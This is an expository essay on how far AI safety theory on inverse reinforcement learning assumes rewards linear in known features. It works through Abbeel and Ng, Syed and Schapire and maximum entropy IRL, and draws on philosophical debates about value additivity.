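# How much AI safety theory assumes that rewards are linear in known features

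## What it means for a reward to be linear in known features

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from experience which actions earn it the most reward over time. A reward function assigns each state, action or response a number for how good it is. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody knows how to write a reward function for driving a car through a town or answering a medical question, and an agent that is good at pursuing a badly written one can do a lot of harm. A large part of AI safety research is therefore about learning the reward function from people's actions, their choices between two outcomes, or their corrections.

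A learner that infers rewards from behaviour needs some prior assumption, because infinitely many reward functions fit any finite record of behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits every record because it makes all actions equally good. The usual assumption in the theory is that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable properties that the designer has listed beforehand, so only the weights remain to be learned. How much this assumes about people depends almost entirely on which properties the designer lists.

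### States, policies and features

In a toy example, a delivery robot receives a parcel at each time step and carries it across town, either slowly or fast. The state is the situation the robot faces, which here is just whether the parcel is ordinary or fragile. The action is what the robot does, which here is the speed it chooses. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go slowly". Half the parcels are fragile, at random, and the robot's speed doesn't affect which kind arrives next. In general, actions do affect later states, which makes reinforcement learning harder than a series of separate choices.

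Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the rate: a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value of a policy π is the discounted total that it earns on average:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

A feature is a measurable property of a state, action or response, written as one number. The robot has two features. *Fast* is 1 for a fast delivery and 0 for a slow one, and *fragile* is 1 for fragile cargo and 0 for ordinary cargo. The features form a vector, φ(s,a). A reward is linear in them when R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … for some fixed list of weights w. The features are known if someone chose them before the weights were learned.

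The occupancy measure of a policy, ρ(s,a), appears constantly in this literature. It is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. Suppose the robot goes fast with ordinary cargo and slowly with fragile cargo. Then "fast, ordinary" has an occupancy of 5, "slow, fragile" has 5, and the other two combinations have 0. A policy's value is the sum of its occupancies times the rewards: V(π) = Σ ρ(s,a)R(s,a). This holds for every reward function. A theorem that relies on value being linear in the occupancy measure therefore assumes nothing about features, although this linearity is easy to confuse with rewards being linear in features.

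A linear reward does add something. Put w·φ in place of R, and the weights come out of the sum:

V(π) = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = Σ ρ(s,a)φ(s,a)

The vector μ(π) holds the feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature that the policy π collects. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights are. An apprentice can therefore do as well as a demonstrator by matching these totals, without learning the demonstrator's reward weights. This is the core of the guarantee that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proved in 2004.

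### Three claims in one formula

Used this way, the formula w·φ makes three separate claims.

Treating a reward as linear in known features assumes that the feature list includes everything that matters and that the designer can compute every feature on it. If a robot's only features are *fast* and *fragile*, its reward function cannot distinguish ringing a doorbell at noon from ringing it at three in the morning, however much data the robot gets about the weights.

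Linearity also means that the features' contributions add together. A given speed, for example, adds the same amount to the reward whatever the cargo is. If the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, the features interact and the assumption fails. The reward can still be a nonlinear function of a physical quantity. If each extra minute saved matters less than the last, the designer can use the logarithm of the minutes saved as the feature, but has to know that the logarithm is the right function.

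The linear model also assumes that reward adds up over time. The value of a whole run is the discounted sum of the rewards at each step, so a step contributes the same whatever came before it. This fails for a customer who forgives two late parcels but closes the account after the third. Adding a count of late parcels to the state fixes the problem, because the penalty can then be assigned to a single step. Nearly all reinforcement learning makes this assumption, including methods whose reward function is a large neural network, so giving up linear features does not remove it.

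Philosophers have separately disputed the claim that value adds up over time. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* compares a life that improves with one that gets worse, where both contain equal amounts of momentary well-being. Many people prefer the improving life, and if well-being added up, that preference would be a mistake. A defender of adding can answer that these people imagine the highs and lows of maturity as more intense than those of childhood, so the lives they compare don't contain equal amounts of well-being. On that reading, moments still add, but the rewards assigned to individual moments were wrong.

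### With enough features, every reward is linear

Any reward function of state and action is linear in some set of features, so calling a reward linear doesn't restrict it until the features are fixed. One such set has a feature for each combination of state and action, equal to 1 for that combination and 0 for all others. If the weight on each feature is the reward for its combination, the weighted sum equals the reward function exactly. For the robot, this takes four features.

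The philosopher Campbell Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, proves a similar result for value in general. Brown shows that whatever values we assign to a finite set of complete possibilities, there are always parts whose values add up to the assigned totals, and gives a formula for them. Oddly, each part is just the denial that one particular possibility is the case. If the four kinds of delivery have the values 0, 1, 0 and −5 used below, then "this is not a fast delivery of fragile cargo" has a value of 11/3. The decomposition saves no work, because there are as many parts as wholes.

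That is also the trouble with one feature per state. Twenty yes-or-no properties need twenty weights in a linear reward, but they have 1,048,576 combinations, and with a feature for each combination nothing learned about one carries over to any other. The assumption has force only when the features are few and come first. (Reward models for language models usually end in a weighted sum as well, but there the network learns the features.)

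The robot example shows what can go wrong. Delivering ordinary cargo fast is mildly good, delivering fragile cargo fast is a disaster, and delivering either slowly is neutral.

| Delivery | True reward | Best linear fit | Fit with a product feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, ordinary | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fast, ordinary | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Slow, fragile | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Fast, fragile | −5 | −3.5 | −5 |

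The linear fit with the smallest total squared error, allowing a constant term, is 1.5 − 2 × *fast* − 3 × *fragile*. The −2 is the average of speed's true effects, which are +1 with ordinary cargo and −5 with fragile cargo. As a result, the fit wrongly ranks slow delivery of ordinary cargo above fast delivery. No weighted sum of these two features can rank fast and slow delivery correctly for both kinds of cargo, because going from slow to fast always changes the reward by the weight on *fast*, and that weight would have to be positive for ordinary cargo and negative for fragile cargo.

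Which mistake the robot makes depends on how common fragile parcels are in the data. If a share p of the parcels is fragile, and both speeds are equally common with both kinds of cargo, the fitted weight on *fast* is 1 − 6p, which rises as fragile parcels become rarer. When half the parcels are fragile, the weight is −2, and the robot goes slowly even with cargo that isn't fragile. When a tenth are fragile, the weight is +0.4, and the robot carries the glassware at full speed.

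Matching feature expectations fails too, because a good policy and a bad one can have the same feature expectations. The sensible policy is to go fast with ordinary cargo and slow with fragile cargo, and the reversed policy is to do the opposite. Both have a discounted total of 5 on *fast* and 5 on *fragile*, but the sensible policy is worth 5 and the reversed one −25.

Adding a third feature, *fast* times *fragile*, fixes all of this. With a weight of 1 on *fast*, 0 on *fragile* and −6 on the product, the weighted sum matches the reward exactly. The sensible policy collects 0 of the new feature and the reversed one collects 5, which accounts for the whole gap of 30 between them. On this description, the original sum failed because the feature list was incomplete. The question of whether human values are "really" linear therefore has no answer until someone names the features. But the designer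 has to know which products matter. Twenty features have 190 pairwise products, and adding products of three, four and more brings the total back to about a million.

### What preferences must be like for a sum to exist

Economists and decision analysts ask which patterns of preference a sum can represent, instead of assuming a sum.

In 1960, Gérard Debreu gave the classic answer for choices without risk. A set of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the ranking of outcomes that differ only in those attributes does not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Debreu proved that if at least three attributes matter, preferences are continuous, and every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others, then some sum v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) reproduces the ranking. The robot's true reward violates preferential independence because the ranking of fast and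 slow reverses depending on the cargo.

Even where Debreu's conditions hold, the reward may not be linear in known features. Each vᵢ may be any curve, and a linear reward requires the designer to know every curve up to its scale. The conditions also fit badly with on-off features like the robot's. Christophe Gonzales points out that the standard theorems need solvability in every attribute (roughly, one can always offset a change in one attribute by adjusting another), which excludes applications where some attributes are discrete. Gonzales also gives an example in which only two attributes are solvable and independence holds, but a further condition that every sum must satisfy does not follow.

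A second gap is that Debreu's sum only has to put outcomes in the right order. The product of two positive quantities x and y is not a sum, but its logarithm is log x + log y. The product and its logarithm rank outcomes identically but can rank gambles differently. A reinforcement learning agent maximises an average over uncertain futures, so its reward needs the right numbers as well as the right order.

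Peter Fishburn gave the condition for gambles in a 1965 paper in *Operations Research*. Now known as additive independence, it requires that preferences between lotteries depend only on the separate probabilities of each attribute's levels, and not on how the levels are combined. The standard test uses two coin flips. One gives either a fast delivery of ordinary cargo or a slow delivery of fragile cargo. The other gives either a slow delivery of ordinary cargo or a fast delivery of fragile cargo. Both offer an even chance of speed and an even chance of fragile cargo, so additive independence requires indifference between them. Under the robot's true reward, however, the first flip is worth 0.5 on average and the second −2.5. These are the values of the earlier sensible and reversed policies, divided by ten. A learner can rely on feature totals and ignore which features occurred together exactly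 when Fishburn's condition holds.

People often violate it, and the decision analyst Ralph Keeney worked out how much structure survives when they do. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, uses a weaker condition. An attribute is utility independent if the ranking of lotteries over that attribute alone stays the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. How much the attribute matters may then depend on the others, but its direction may not. For two attributes x and y, with each utility set to zero at the worst level, independence of x gives

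u(x,y) = u(y) + c(y)·u(x)

for some positive c(y), and independence of y gives

u(x,y) = u(x) + d(x)·u(y).

Set the right-hand sides equal and rearrange, and (c(y) − 1)/u(y) = (d(x) − 1)/u(x). The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x, so both must equal a constant k. Substituting back,

u(x,y) = u(x) + u(y) + k·u(x)·u(y).

If k is zero, this is a plain sum. Otherwise, 1 + ku is the product of 1 + ku(x) and 1 + ku(y), which is why Keeney calls the form multiplicative. The form stays compact with more attributes because one extra number, k, covers all the interactions. Another of Keeney's theorems reduces the number of independence conditions to check. If two overlapping groups of attributes are each utility independent, then so are their union, their intersection and their differences.

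A robot with a milder reward would fit this form. Suppose slow fragile delivery is worth 0, fast fragile 1, slow ordinary 2 and fast ordinary 6. Speed then adds 1 for fragile deliveries and 4 for ordinary ones, and k = 1.5 reproduces all four values. The original robot does not fit, because no positive c(y) can turn a gain from speed into a loss. The product feature can represent its reward only because the feature's weight, −6 here, can take any value.

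Keeney also suggests arranging attributes in a grid, with a row for each feature, such as cost or pollution, and a column for each time period. Adding across features and adding across time are then the same kind of assumption, and each has to be checked separately.

### Kagan's objection to adding up moral factors

Moral philosophers often argue by comparing two cases that differ in only one respect. James Rachels used this method in 1975 to argue against the view that killing is worse than letting die. In one case, a man drowns his cousin. In the other, a man sets out to drown his cousin, finds him already drowning, and stands by. Neither man seems worse than the other. Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in euthanasia either.

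Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, called these "contrast arguments" and objected that they tacitly assume each factor adds its own amount to the moral standing of an act, and so contributes the same amount in every pair of cases. If factors interact, killing could make no moral difference in the case of the two cousins and a large difference in a hospital. Someone who tests the robot's speed on ordinary parcels and applies the result to glassware makes the same mistake.

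A view often credited to Kant has the same structure as the robot example. On this view, happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious, so no fixed weight on happiness can represent it.

Geoff Keeling proves the point with an example in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*. A bomb goes off only if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in opposite positions. Both are up now, and two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip a different switch at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. Suppose a villain who succeeds counts as 1 and one who fails counts as −1, and we want weights w₁ and w₂ that make the weighted sum zero or more in exactly the cases where we ought to panic. If both succeed, w₁ + w₂ must be negative. If both fail, −w₁ − w₂ must be negative. Adding the two requirements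 gives 0 < 0, so no such weights exist. Machine learning researchers have known this for decades as the exclusive-or problem.

Keeling does not think the bomb example refutes the additive view, because there is a good reply. We have reason to panic because the bomb will explode, and the villains matter only because they lead to the explosion. If the explosion is listed as the factor, the difficulty disappears. Schwarz applies this kind of reply generally in *Is value additive?*. Someone who enjoys cycling and enjoys music but dislikes the two together must also care about something else, such as being able to concentrate. In Kant's case, the extra feature is desert, people getting what they deserve. Brown's illustrative values are 6 for virtuous and happy, 4 for virtuous and unhappy, 2 for vicious and unhappy, and 0 for vicious and happy. These are exactly the totals if virtue is worth 4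 and desert is worth 2. The same values are additive in one pair of features (virtue and desert) but not in another (virtue and happiness), a point Brown credits to Graham Oddie.

Replacing one pair of features with another does not always make a reward additive. A reward over four cases can be additive in two yes-or-no features only if the cases split into two pairs with equal total rewards. The robot's rewards of 0, 1, 0 and −5 do not split that way, so the third feature is necessary.

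The reply succeeds, but it makes additivity compatible with any assignment of values to complete outcomes. Schwarz openly accepts that additivity then rules nothing out and serves only as a discipline for thinking about value. Brown concludes that additivity is a "non-issue" for propositions and states of affairs, since only complete possibilities matter in practice. That seems right for someone who already knows how good every complete possibility is. But a learner sees only a few outcomes and has to infer the values of the rest from their parts, so choosing the wrong parts makes its estimates worse even when a right choice exists.

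In *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, Ralph Wedgwood argues more ambitiously that reasons have to add. He assumes that every reason for an act rests on some value, such as fidelity or self-interest, and that an uncertain prospect's score on each value is an average over what might happen, with room for caution about risk. If two acts score equally on every value, there is equally much reason for both. If the first act scores higher on one value and lower on none, there is more reason for the first. From these premises Wedgwood derives a weighted sum, using the mathematics that John Harsanyi used in 1955 to derive a weighted sum of individual utilities for society. The argument is valid, but Wedgwood only sketches a defence of the premises, and the one about equal scores comes very close to assuming what Fishburn's condition requires. That premise is false if the values are *fast* and *fragile*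 themselves, so the conclusion depends on whether the values on the list are the right ones.

In *How Do Reasons Accrue?*, Nair adapts an example from John Horty. Heat is a reason not to go for a run, and so is rain, but the two together may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Nair treats some reasons as derived from more basic ones and adds only the basic ones. Wedgwood similarly proposes a single value, how onerous the run would be, that depends on heat and rain jointly. Wedgwood also allows that the list of relevant values and their weights might change with the situation. Family loyalty, for example, may drop out altogether for someone sitting on an appointments committee. A reward w·φ with known features keeps both the list and the weights fixed, so the features have to account for all of these complications. A designer who wants to include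 onerousness or fidelity must first write a program that computes onerousness from the weather, or fidelity from the history of a promise.

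## The first inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, 2000 to 2007

The first algorithm for inferring a reward from behaviour, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), was for small worlds. It gave every state its own unknown reward and used no features. For worlds with too many states, the paper wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features to keep the calculation manageable. Four years later, a guarantee about how well the learner would behave depended on the same sum.

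### Which rewards explain a policy

Suppose a learner is given an expert's whole policy and the dynamics of the world, meaning the probability that each action leads from each state to each other state. The problem is to find which reward functions would make that policy optimal.

Write R for the list of rewards, one per state. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities when following the expert, and P_a the matrix for some other action a. A state's value under the expert's policy is its reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so V = R + γPV, which rearranges to V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average:

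(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every state and every alternative action a.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner chooses at each step whether to spend the next step in the hall or the kitchen, and an expert always sends it to the kitchen. The condition then requires only that the reward for the kitchen be at least as high as the reward for the hall. Kitchen and hall rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 0.01 and 0, −3 and −7, and 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition in any world, because it makes the left side of every inequality zero.

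Komanduru and Honorio (2019) describe the condition geometrically in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each inequality is a point, and a reward fits if all the points lie on one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to that reward. If the points surround the origin, only the zero reward fits. If they all lie strictly to one side of some such plane, infinitely many rewards fit, even when rewards that differ only in scale are counted as one.

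So something other than the behaviour has to pick the reward. Ng and Russell used a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It maximises

Σ (advantage of the expert's action over the best alternative) − λ Σ |R(s)|

over all states, subject to the inequalities above and a cap on the size of each reward. The first term favours rewards under which the expert's choices are clearly right, and the second favours rewards that are zero in most states. With a cap of 1, the vacuum cleaner's program returns +1 for the kitchen and −1 for the hall whenever λ is below 2. Above 2 the penalty wins, and the answer is the zero reward again.

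The expert's behaviour fits rewards of +1 and −1 no better than rewards of 0.01 and 0. The difference matters when the world changes. Suppose that entering the kitchen now carries a one-off penalty of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, a robot with the first reward still enters, while a robot with the second stays in the hall, because an endless stay in the kitchen is worth only 0.1 more to it than staying in the hall. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey covering both economics and machine learning, makes the general point that rewards which explain the same behaviour can predict different behaviour under new dynamics.

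Degenerate rewards such as zero are still a practical problem. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) avoids them by maximising the gap between the expert and a policy known to be worse. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still uses the set of fitting rewards, which it defines through occupancy measures. A reward fits if the expert's occupancies earn at least as much under it as any other policy's. Neither definition of the set mentions features.

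### Why the weighted sum came in

A table of rewards stops working when there are too many states to list. A car's position and speed vary continuously, which makes the number of unknown rewards infinite. Ng and Russell therefore replaced the table with a weighted sum of chosen functions of the state,

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s),

which leaves only d numbers to find. Values are linear in rewards, so they are also linear in the α's, and the problem remains a linear program. There are still infinitely many inequalities, one for each state and alternative action, so the program has to use a sample of them, as Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, explains in lecture slides on the method.

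The restriction can cause problems even when the expert is perfect. If the reward is a weighted sum of *fast* and *fragile*, the delivery robot's sensible policy is optimal only when the weight on *fast* is zero, and then all policies score the same. With the wrong features, a degenerate reward like this can be the only one that makes the expert's policy optimal.

Ng and Russell also considered the more realistic case where the learner sees only a sample of the expert's behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the procedure. The learner starts with a random policy and looks for weights under which the expert does better than that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a list of policies to compare with the expert, and looks for new weights under which the expert does better than every policy on the list.

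### Matching the expert without finding the weights

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept this loop but changed the goal to finding a policy as good as the expert's. They no longer required the reward they found to be the right one.

In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng wrote that they could both drive, but that neither could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They suggested in a footnote that the true reward is perhaps "personal happiness", and that the practical problem is to express happiness as a function of the state. To get around this, they assumed that the designer can list the features that matter, such as collisions and lanes, and that only the trade-offs between them are unknown. The true reward is then R*(s) = w*·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w* is the list of unknown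 weights. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so rewards lie between −1 and 1. They also assumed that the expert is trying to maximise R*, though not necessarily succeeding.

The proof starts from the identity V(π) = w·μ(π). Suppose the apprentice's feature expectations μ(π) lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then

|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

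The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the weight vector w has length at most 1. The resulting bound is the same for every allowed w, so it applies to the apprentice whichever one the expert has in mind.

What remains is to find such a policy, and Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms. The max-margin version works like this:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
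2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for a reward with those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

When the loop stops, at least one policy in the collection scores at most ε below the expert under any allowed weights. Which policy that is depends on the weights, which the learner doesn't know. A person can test the policies and choose one, or the apprentice can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of μ_E.

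The guarantee for the mixture applies to averages over runs. If the only relevant feature were distance to the car in front, an apprentice could match the average of a driver who always keeps a moderate distance by tailgating on half its trips and hanging far back on the rest. The two are equally good if reward is linear in that distance, but the apprentice is worse if tailgating loses much more reward than hanging back gains.

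The projection algorithm replaces step 2 with simple geometry. It keeps a single point, the feature expectations of the best mixture so far, and uses the vector from that point to μ_E as the weights. After computing the best policy for those weights, it moves the point to the place closest to μ_E on the line between the old point and the new policy's feature expectations. This method needs no optimisation solver, and it converged slightly faster in the experiments.

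In both algorithms, the weights set the direction of the next search. Abbeel and Ng state that the method may never recover the expert's reward.

### A million demonstrations in theory and a few in practice

Abbeel and Ng proved two theorems about these algorithms. With k features, both algorithms stop after at most

O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1−γ)ε) ) )

iterations. That assumes the learner knows μ_E exactly. In practice it has to average over m demonstrations, and the other theorem gives a number that is enough for the apprentice's value to fall no more than ε below the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ:

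m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ).

For 10 features, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 20/0.01² = 200,000 and the natural logarithm of 400 is about 5.99, so the theorem requires about 1.2 million demonstrations. With γ = 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10, so ε = 0.1 means accuracy within 1% of the maximum. Relaxing this to 10% reduces the number of demonstrations to about 12,000.

The experiments needed far fewer demonstrations than the theorem's bound. In one, Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square regions, with one feature for each. About a tenth of the regions carried a reward, and 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. For accuracy within 1% of the maximum, with δ = 0.05 and the experiment's γ of 0.99, the bound is about ten million demonstrations. In the experiment, only a few were enough to bring the apprentice close to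 the expert. An agent that copied the expert's action in each cell the expert had visited, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more.

Part of the gap arises because the theorem covers the worst possible weights and world, and the test on this grid used neither. The test also favored the method in two ways. Abbeel and Ng generated the true reward from the same 64 features that they gave the learner, so the linear assumption held exactly. They also scored the best policy in the final collection, and identifying it requires knowing the true reward or asking someone who does.

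The other experiment used a driving simulator. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from "nice" (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane) to "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). The learner had 15 features, which recorded the lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. After 30 iterations, the researchers picked a policy by looking at the results. In every case the learner recognisably imitated the demonstrated style, and the weight on collisions was negative for the nice driver and positive for the nasty one.

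A single demonstration can't determine 15 averages precisely, though, and the match was sometimes loose. The nasty driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the apprentice 32%. The experiment had no true reward, so the resulting loss in reward can't be measured. The experiment is evidence that a short list of well-chosen features captures a lot of what makes a driving style recognisable, but it shouldn't be treated as a test of the theorem.

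### What an error in the features costs

All of this assumes that the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the listed features. Abbeel and Ng remark briefly that if the reward is instead w*·φ(s) plus some error, the algorithm "still enjoys a graceful degradation of performance" and falls short of the expert by an amount at most on the order of the largest error.

The words "the order of" hide a large factor. Suppose the error in any one state is at most e, in either direction. A policy's value is then w*·μ(π) plus the discounted total of the errors it meets along the way. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), that total lies between −e/(1−γ) and e/(1−γ). The expert may meet only favourable errors and the apprentice only unfavourable ones, so two policies with identical feature expectations can differ in value by as much as

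2e/(1−γ).

With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 20. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so a policy can be worth at most 100, and an error of 0.1 per step can reduce its value by a fifth of that maximum.

The delivery robot example shows that the worst case can happen. The best weighted sum of *fast* and *fragile*, with a constant added, is wrong by 1.5 for each of the four kinds of delivery. The error is +1.5 at every step under the sensible policy and −1.5 at every step under the reversed policy. With γ = 0.9, the largest gap the formula allows is 2 × 1.5/0.1 = 30, and the two policies' values, 5 and −25, differ by exactly 30.

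More demonstrations don't help, because they only improve the estimate of μ_E, and both policies have the same feature expectations.

How graceful the degradation is therefore depends on e, the largest error in any state, however rare that state is. Small inaccuracies keep e small even when they are spread over many states, but e is large if no feature registers something catastrophic. If two states have the same features but their true rewards differ by D, any reward computed from the features is wrong by at least D/2 in one of them. Suppose a clear road is worth +1 and a road with a child on it, at the same speed and in the same lane, is worth −1. If no feature registers the child, e is at least 1. With γ = 0.99 the bound is then at least 200, which is the whole distance between the best and worst possible values, so it guarantees nothing.

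The actual loss may be much smaller, since it depends on how often the apprentice enters the bad states compared with the expert. The algorithm does not directly steer the apprentice away from these states, but the apprentice may still avoid them by luck or because they tend to occur with something the features measure.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) give an example in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. Five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from left to right. The learner has one feature, which registers whether it is in the middle cell. The expert heads for the right-hand end and then alternates between the last two cells. A policy that heads left and alternates between the first two cells has identical feature expectations, so a learner that matches the expert perfectly may collect the worst rewards in the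 row. They also show that a more mediocre demonstration, in which the teacher hovers around the middle cell, would be safer because the learner's possible misreadings would lose less reward.

Abbeel and Ng reply in their discussion that the assumption is "fairly unrestrictive" if the set of features is rich enough, and point to the extreme case of one feature for every state and action. The formula can then represent any reward, but the theorem becomes much weaker. Using one feature for each of the grid's 16,384 cells raises the sufficient number of demonstrations from ten million to about 4.4 billion. That increase understates the problem, because the theorem also requires the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1. A reward of 1 in every cell has weights that add up to 16,384, so it must be divided by that number before the theorem applies.

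### Doing better than the expert

The bound limits how much better the apprentice can do than the demonstrator, as well as how much worse, so an apprentice that matches a bad driver's feature expectations drives badly. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, calls the method direct imitation and notes that it reproduces "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration.

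Christiano also describes a case in which copying the human lowers the learner's score. In a video game, a human player sometimes collects a star that the learner can't reach. Collecting stars then best distinguishes the human from the learner, so the algorithm puts its weight on stars. The learner scores lower because it chases them, even if it could have matched the human's score. The theorems assume that the learner can find an optimal policy for any weights it tries, and the failure occurs because it can't do so here, not because rewards are assumed to be linear.

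In 2007, Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* showed how to outperform a bad expert when the designer knows the sign of every weight. A designer often knows that speed is good and collisions are bad, other things being equal, without knowing how many minutes a collision is worth. If the designer flips the bad features (so that "collision" becomes "no collision"), all the weights are zero or more and can be scaled to add up to 1.

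Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The apprentice chooses a policy, possibly a random mixture, and an adversary chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert:

v* = max over policies ψ, min over weights w, of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].

This number is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same if the adversary chooses the weights first. The apprentice can then answer with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. The number is positive if some policy collects more of every feature than the expert does. For example, if the expert's totals are 5 for speed and 5 for safety, and another policy's are 8 and 6, the other policy is better by at least 1 whatever the weights are. This would not follow if the weights could be negative.

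Their algorithm keeps a weight on each feature. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did worst relative to the expert. The final apprentice picks one of these policies at random. With enough rounds and demonstrations, its value is with high probability at least V(π_E) + v* − ε.

The number of rounds grows with log k, while the projection algorithm's bound grows with k log k. The bound on demonstrations improves in a similar way. If there are no other errors, it falls only from about 1.2 million to 1.1 million in the earlier example with 10 features, but from about 212 million to 1.9 million with 1,000 features. Syed and Schapire believe that their tighter analysis of the demonstrations also applies to the projection algorithm. They also include the term 2e/(1−γ) explicitly, and the theorem gives a guarantee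 only when ε is larger than that term.

They tested both algorithms in a driving simulator with three features, for speed, collisions and leaving the road.

| Demonstration | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Syed and Schapire | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
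| | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Syed and Schapire | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Syed and Schapire | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The fast expert drives at top speed and ignores collisions. The apprentice can't slow down without risking a loss, since the adversary could put all the weight on speed, but it can hit fewer cars. The bad expert drives slowly and aims for other cars, and with this expert the apprentice behaves just as it does with none. The apprentice improves on the experts entirely because the designer knew whether each feature raises or lowers the reward.

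A designer who isn't sure whether a feature's weight is positive or negative can include both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, v* drops to zero and the apprentice goes back to imitating the expert.

However, some features have no fixed sign. Declaring speed good, for example, could lead the delivery robot to break glassware. Missing features are also more dangerous here than under imitation. Suppose an expert sometimes swerves off the road to avoid a pedestrian, and the features include driving on grass but not the pedestrian. A learner that matches feature expectations will still leave the road about as often as the expert, though perhaps at the wrong moments. An apprentice told that leaving the road is bad will treat the expert's swerves as mistakes and not copy them.

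## Probabilistic methods and the first nonlinear rewards, 2006 to 2018

Many policies can match an expert's feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithms return whichever one the search happens to reach. The next methods instead chose using a probability model of the demonstrator, which also allowed for the demonstrator's mistakes. With a linear reward, this model was easy to fit and came with guarantees. From 2011 on, researchers replaced the linear reward with more flexible functions, each of which lost some advantage of the linear form.

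### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a probability distribution over whole paths that matches the expert's average feature totals. Many distributions do, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The chosen distribution favours no path over another except as the matching requires. If actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

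P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w).

Here ζ is a path, f(ζ) is the sum of the feature vectors along it, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The learner then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If f̃ is the average of the demonstrated feature totals, the average log-probability of the demonstrations is

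L(w) = w·f̃ − log Z(w).

The gradient of the first term is f̃. The gradient of log Z is the gradient of Z divided by Z, which is Σ f(ζ)exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w), and each exponential divided by Z is just the probability of that path. So

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ)f(ζ),

which is the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals that the model expects. Suppose two routes differ only in that one has a left turn, and drivers take that one on 20% of trips. With a weight of zero, the model expects 50%, so the gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the weight on left turns falls. It stops falling at ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.39, where the model also expects 20%.

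Because the reward is linear in w, the second derivative of L is minus the covariance matrix of the feature totals. L is therefore concave (it never curves upwards), so climbing the gradient from any starting point leads to the best weights. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the expected feature totals equal the demonstrated ones and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies. These results hold exactly only for deterministic dynamics. For random dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

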